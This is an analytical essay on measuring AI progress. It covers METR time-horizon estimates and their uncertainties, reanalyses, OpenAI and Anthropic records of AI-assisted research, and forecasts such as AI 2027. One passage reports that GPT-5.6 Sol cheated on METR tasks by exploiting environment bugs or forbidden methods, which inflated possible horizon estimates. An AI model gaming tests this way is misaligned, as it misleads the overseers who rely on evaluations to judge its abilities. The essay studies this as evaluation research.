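Kinniment and colleagues included some tasks that call for judgement, and found models weaker where feedback is slow or unclear. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review. Designing good evaluations is a large part of METR's job, so this result bears directly on whether AI can take over AI research. In another task, models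 scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

A single round of such tests can't establish how fast models are improving at them. Older evidence suggests that models don't necessarily improve more slowly on tasks they do worse at. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the task was novel or its environment changed during the work. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but they improved at a similar pace on messy and clean tasks. METR later found similar exponential trends in other fields, though the time horizons differed widely. But Kwa and colleagues scored even the messy tasks automatically, so those tasks are only a partial guide to work like designing evaluations.

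### Why a model's horizon is so uncertain

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra, who works at METR, declined to take the estimate of about 12 hours literally, mainly because there are too few long tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the January version take eight hours or more, METR had human times for just five of those 31, and none is longer than 30 hours. A few tasks can therefore change the result substantially. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, the horizon fell from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because the model had done very well on a handful of public machine-learning problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on those problems.

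For horizons close to the length of the suite's longest tasks, the estimate also depends heavily on the shape of the fitted curve. Until March 2026, METR mistakenly included a penalty on steep curves (a form of regularisation) in its calculation. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

The logistic curve can also lower a model's measured time horizon when the model improves. It predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so when a strong model occasionally fails one, the fitted curve becomes shallower. A shallower curve crosses the 80% line earlier and the 50% line later. METR showed the size of the effect by recalculating Opus 4.6's horizons as if it had succeeded every time on tasks shorter than 15 minutes. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours, but its 50% horizon, the headline number, fell from 12 hours to 9. METR (2026)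 also noted that improving on very hard tasks can lower a model's 80% horizon, because two parameters are too few to fit both ends of the curve.

The human times are noisy as well. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within about a factor of 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of 4. METR has probably overestimated the longest-looking tasks the most, since the highest values in noisy data tend to be overestimates. Correcting for this might reduce the 50% horizons of the best models by about 30%, though METR could not rule out any reduction from 0% to 60%. The even longer tasks in the November update have the same weakness unless METR timed people on them, which would be very expensive.

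Cheating caused the widest disagreement over a single model. In METR's tests, cheating means exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method that the task forbids. METR detected it more often in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent program, and the horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored those runs:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
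|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | over 270 hours | not given |

The standard rule may be too harsh, since a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it without cheating. Counting cheating as success is too generous. Leaving the runs out removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, a gap equal to more than 16 months of progress at the November pace. METR called none of the three estimates a robust measurement. It concluded that Sol was not far beyond other leading models, based partly on the long-term trend and partly on other benchmark results that OpenAI had shared. That judgement is sensible, but because it relies partly on the trend, Sol can't count as separate evidence for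 the trend.

### Is every tenfold increase the same?

METR's chart uses a logarithmic scale, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is the same distance as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested whether the two steps are equally hard for AI by reanalysing the results of 26 AI models on METR's 228 tasks. METR assumes that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time, whereas Nguyen and Fithian estimated the shape of the relationship from the data.

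Difficulty was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes of human time and rose in close to a straight line elsewhere. A model that can do three-minute tasks therefore needs only a little more ability to do half-hour ones, but much more to go from half-hour tasks to five-hour ones. The new curves also predicted results better than METR's method on families of tasks that Nguyen and Fithian had held back from the fit. The improvement was largest for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates for those models lie outside METR's 95% intervals.

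Gregory Lewis made the same objection to the ECI's points, but here its size and location have been measured. It affects the trend less than one might expect. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's underlying ability without converting it into human time. When they rescaled these estimates to fit METR's chart, the points landed almost exactly on METR's original ones. METR's line therefore seems to track the growth of ability on these tasks well, even where the times in minutes are wrong. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the growth is exponential.

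The leading models passed the flat stretch some time ago, but there may be others. Difficulty may not keep rising in a straight line beyond 30 hours, where METR's suite used to end. If it flattens somewhere between 40 and 200 hours, a modest gain in ability could bring the horizon to 200 hours early. If it steepens, the horizon could stall even while models keep improving at the same pace.

### The slope is sturdier than the level

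Kwa and colleagues wrote in the first paper that they trusted the slope of the trend more than the horizon of any one model, because the same errors affect every model's horizon. If METR's tasks happen to be easy for AI, for example, every horizon comes out too long. If they are all too long by the same factor c, each point on a logarithmic scale moves up by log c, and the slope of the trend line stays the same.

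*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis dated 29 November, tested how errors in the human times affect the trend. It allowed for the small number of attempts behind many of the times, the failed attempts that METR leaves out, and the tasks that no one completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but counting the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, presumably because the people who gave up would have needed longer than those who finished. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

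METR's estimate of the doubling time may be too long if its stronger experts tended to take on the harder tasks. The recorded times for those tasks would then be too short compared with the times for easy ones, and METR would underestimate the horizons of recent models more than those of older ones. ErnestScribbler could not check this without more data from METR.

The 10% figure covers only errors in the human times. The choice of tasks and models matters more. Adding new tasks in January cut the doubling time for models since 2023 by about a fifth, and starting the trend in 2024 instead of 2019 cut the doubling time by more than half. There is good evidence that the horizon has grown exponentially since 2019, with a recent doubling time of between two and five months. Any single model's horizon is uncertain by at least a factor of two.

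The growth rate is the sturdier number, but it can still contribute more of the error in a forecast than the starting level does. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, changing the starting level by a factor of 2.3 moves a predicted date by only about four months, however distant the date is. An error in the growth rate compounds, so the range of 5× to 50× for annual growth gives forecasts that differ by a factor of 10 after one year and 100 after two. The one-year spread is already about twice the spread from a factor of 2.3 either way in the level.

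## Records of real work, and how forecasters read the trends

AI developers disagree about which trends bear on risk. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss and proposed that AI companies use such figures to set limits they would promise not to cross until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* with Anthropic's own loss curve but saw drawbacks in basing limits on loss. Pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems.

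Many forecasters now track AI R&D acceleration instead, meaning how many times faster AI progress is than in a reference period. If AI speeds up its own development, people have less time to respond. Suppose dangerous models are three years away at the old pace, and the safeguards against them take two years to build. If progress doubles in speed, the models arrive in eighteen months, six months before the safeguards, unless AI also speeds up work on the safeguards.

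In *When AI Builds AI*, Toner, Beers and colleagues report that some observers think automated research could bring rapid acceleration and weaken human control, while others see it as a mundane extension of existing tools. In a May review, METR (2026) criticised an Anthropic risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it replaces researchers. METR also found the report's staff survey too small and too coarse to be much use, and asked for indicators that change earlier.

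### What OpenAI's researchers delegate

OpenAI has published the most detailed records of AI doing real research work. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI estimates that in October, agents working without help completed 46% of delegated tasks that would take a human two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

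Researchers also changed what they delegated, so better models may not account for the whole rise. Suppose agents complete 60% of clearly specified tasks and 10% of vague ones. If the share of clear tasks rose from 26% to 72%, the overall success rate would double from 23% to 46% without any improvement in the models. A shift that large in seven months seems unlikely. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) described researchers delegating more high-level and long tasks over time, which would tend to lower the success rate.

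The success rates are estimates. For its September figures, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether each task had succeeded and how long a human would have needed, and it left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the preceding six months had needed at least one human intervention. The unassisted rate matters because an agent that needs human help saves less time than its success suggests.

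Usage has grown faster than success. The median researcher used a little over $600 of computation a day at list prices in mid-August and $2,400 by October. But usage is a measure of activity, and OpenAI expects such measures to grow faster than research as a whole speeds up, because the tasks hardest to automate become the bottleneck. Researchers whom OpenAI interviewed for the November figures complained that agents had poor research judgement. They credited humans with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

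### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) addresses whether the company as a whole is advancing faster, which success rates on tasks don't show. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks studying data on released and unreleased models, training compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. The main measure was Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, the combined benchmark score. METR concluded that Anthropic's models had been improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast since October 2025 as before.

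| Estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from Anthropic's internal index | 1.9× (95% interval 1.5× to 2.8×) |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2× (plausibly 1.3× to 3×) |
| Range across ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1× to 2.9× |
| With other companies' models included | 1.4× |

The earlier rate covers March 2024 to October 2025, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) That period includes the first reasoning models, so their arrival in 2024 can't explain the doubling. The result depends heavily on unreleased models. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could argue that Anthropic made one large jump with Claude Mythos and then continued at the old pace.

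METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, but that doesn't establish that AI assistance does, and there was no controlled experiment. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers. METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders can therefore check the evidence for an acceleration much better than the evidence that AI caused it.

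*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that if AI has doubled the pace of AI progress, it must have sped up researchers' work by far more than 2×. Progress in effective compute comes from larger training runs and better methods. If the two contribute equally and only methods speed up, methods must improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times. Finding better methods takes experiments as well as labour. If the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of labour, tripling the rate takes nine times the labour, and doubling it takes four times. Good ideas also run out sooner when researchers find them faster, which brings Cotra's estimate of the speedup in researchers' work to perhaps 10×.

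Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12×, but self-reports are weak evidence, and the square-root rule is an assumption. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In a more cautious calculation based on this increase, Kwa (2026) assumes the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and infers that coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's model and its conclusion.

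Anthropic's safety policy had already set a threshold for this situation. It is met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic warned in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra thinks METR's findings show that it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold by mid-July. The 2× threshold is hard to apply because the plausible range for the speedup runs from 1.3× to 3×.

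### Do benchmarks overstate what models can do at work?

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that forecasters have relied on tests that barely resemble real research. Naam converted models' ECI scores into METR time horizons and compared them with horizons from OpenAI's and Google's records of internal use. At 80% success, the benchmark-based horizon was 33 times OpenAI's for the same models and 41 times Google's. When Naam instead used the estimated benchmark frontier on 1 September, 26.7 hours, the ratios rose to 133 and 177. These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

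OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check. Fitting METR's type of curve to the two October rates, with each task range placed at its geometric midpoint, gives an 80% horizon of 16 minutes, close to Naam's figure. The same calculation for March gives 13 minutes, so the 80% horizon barely moved. But the 50% horizon rose from about 51 minutes to 2 hours 13 minutes, doubling roughly every five months. Naam's claim that real-world horizons are growing much more slowly than forecast is therefore much stronger at 80% success than at 50%. But even the 80% figures are shaky, because they extend the curve far below two hours, the length of the shortest tasks in the data.

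Critics have replied that the ECI may be the wrong way to link benchmarks to real work. A small difference in index points converts to a large difference in hours. If the ECI rises 14 points a year while horizons grow tenfold, an error of five points changes the horizon by a factor of 2.3. This is a real weakness, but the error would have to be about 21 points to produce a 33-fold gap by itself.

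They also point out that some delegated tasks are impossible. A researcher may ask an agent to fix a fault that lies in another team's system, or to find an effect that isn't there. If a fifth of OpenAI's tasks were impossible, a perfect agent would score 80%. Removing those tasks from the October figures would raise the 80% horizon from 16 minutes to 44. That would close part of the gap, though nobody outside OpenAI knows what share of the tasks is impossible.

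Differences in how the human times are estimated may matter more than either objection. METR times people who are new to the code, and in its comparison they took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. If OpenAI's classifier estimates how long an OpenAI researcher would need, it gives the same job a much shorter time. Dividing the 33-fold gap by 5 to 18 leaves a gap of about 2 to 7 times, which impossible tasks and errors in the conversion could explain.

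Selection has the opposite effect, because researchers probably keep back tasks that they expect agents to fail. Agents' success rate across all of the researchers' work would therefore be lower than on the tasks they delegate. The costlier tests that Kinniment and colleagues added, some of them with slow or unclear feedback, also bring METR's results closer to OpenAI's experience, and Naam credits METR with trying to close the gap. The ratio of 33 is therefore a poor measure of how far benchmarks exaggerate agents' abilities. Naam is still right about the practical point, since when an OpenAI researcher delegated a task of four to eight hours in October, the agent finished it without help about one time in three.

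This evidence doesn't establish what is happening at Anthropic, which may be ahead of both companies. Anthropic publishes a different measure, the share of its AI research and development that Claude leads. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. The measure relies partly on Claude's own ratings, and Claude could not necessarily finish the tasks it leads without supervision.

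### One scenario, both late and early

AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI taking over coding and then research, and reaching superintelligence during 2027. Its many dated predictions can be checked against events. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo judged in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on the quantitative predictions was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. With more data, they later raised this to about 75%.

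The average covers very different results:

| Indicator | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Top score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| First $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |

Lifland and Kokotajlo found that the time horizon was at 1.04 or 0.66 times the predicted pace, depending on which version of the prediction they used. The versions differ because the originally published graph contained an error. They judged that the speed-up of AI research was behind schedule, mainly because they had lowered their estimate of how much AI was already helping in early 2025.

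The scenario's final phase runs from about 21 to 33 months after publication. If progress moves at 65% of the scenario's pace, dividing those figures by 0.65 gives 32 to 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, the phase would run from about August 2027 to December 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected it later, from mid-2028 to mid-2030, because they thought growth in compute and research staff would slow.

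In August the project's forecasters added two indicators, AI companies' revenue and how much AI speeds up coding, because nobody knows what time horizon would imply full automation of coding. Revenue is harder to inflate than a test score, since customers have to pay. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that frontier companies' combined revenue grew 3.2× in 2024, 4.7× in 2025 and at an annualised 8× in 2026. But OpenAI's revenue has been growing 3–4× a year and Anthropic's about 10×, so the combined rate would rise towards 10× as Anthropic's share increases, even if neither company's growth accelerated.

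The largest revision came in November. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, used METR's assessment of Anthropic to derive a 1.7× speed-up due to AI alone, which corresponds to roughly 80% of the extra pace. That put AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. In August, even the most aggressive of their model-based forecasts, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo had previously given a 50% chance of this before 2029.

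Benchmark scores can lag behind the scenario while research acceleration runs ahead of it, because its authors had to guess how much a given level of capability would speed up research, and models may help more than they guessed. Lifland and colleagues now think that each additional ECI point has recently added more to research speed than earlier points did. AI advanced between February and November, but some of the change also comes from the forecasters getting a far better estimate of acceleration.

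The forecasters' simpler extrapolations use different inputs, including staff reports of productivity and Anthropic's figures on automation, and give dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because several inputs come from Anthropic and the forecasters say METR's assessment was the biggest single influence on their new views. They also published quickly and warned of possible modelling errors.

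Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, expects a much longer wait. In a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation and about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI better than any human expert. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* accepts that agents can speed up narrow work with checkable results, such as making models more efficient, but doubts that such gains add up to broad self-improvement. It argues that agents still lack creativity and judgement in open-ended research, and that limits on compute could slow progress even if they acquired both. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

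### How far one observation should move a forecast

Diagnostic value, the ratio of an observation's probabilities under two scenarios, helps to show which of these trends should change a forecaster's mind. Suppose a forecaster gives even odds to a fast scenario, in which AI automates AI research by 2028, and a slow one, in which that takes until 2040. Suppose METR's time horizon has an 80% chance of continuing its exponential growth for another year in the fast scenario and a 60% chance in the slow one. If the growth continues, belief in the fast scenario rises to

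0.8 / (0.8 + 0.6) = 57%

A year of rapid growth has raised the forecaster's belief in the fast scenario by only seven points, since someone who shares Erdil's view can also expect horizons on checkable tasks to keep growing while open-ended research stays hard to automate. A break in the trend would be more informative. It has a probability of 20% in the fast scenario and 40% in the other, so it would lower belief in the fast scenario to 33%.

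Now suppose that AI doubles the pace of its own development, and that this has a 50% chance by the end of 2026 in the fast scenario but only 10% in the slow one. Observing it moves belief to

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1) = 83%

The second observation is less likely than the first in both scenarios, but it is much stronger evidence because it is so unlikely in the slow scenario. This is why one assessment of Anthropic could change forecasts more than years of rising benchmark scores.

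The 83% figure applies only if the forecaster knows the doubling has happened. If an assessment always detects a real doubling but has a 20% chance of reporting one when none has occurred, it has a 60% chance of reporting a doubling in the fast scenario and a 28% chance in the slow one. A positive report then raises belief in the fast scenario only to 68%. Publishing the redacted evidence could make a false alarm easier to rule out, and a second assessment at another company would help even more if it used different data.
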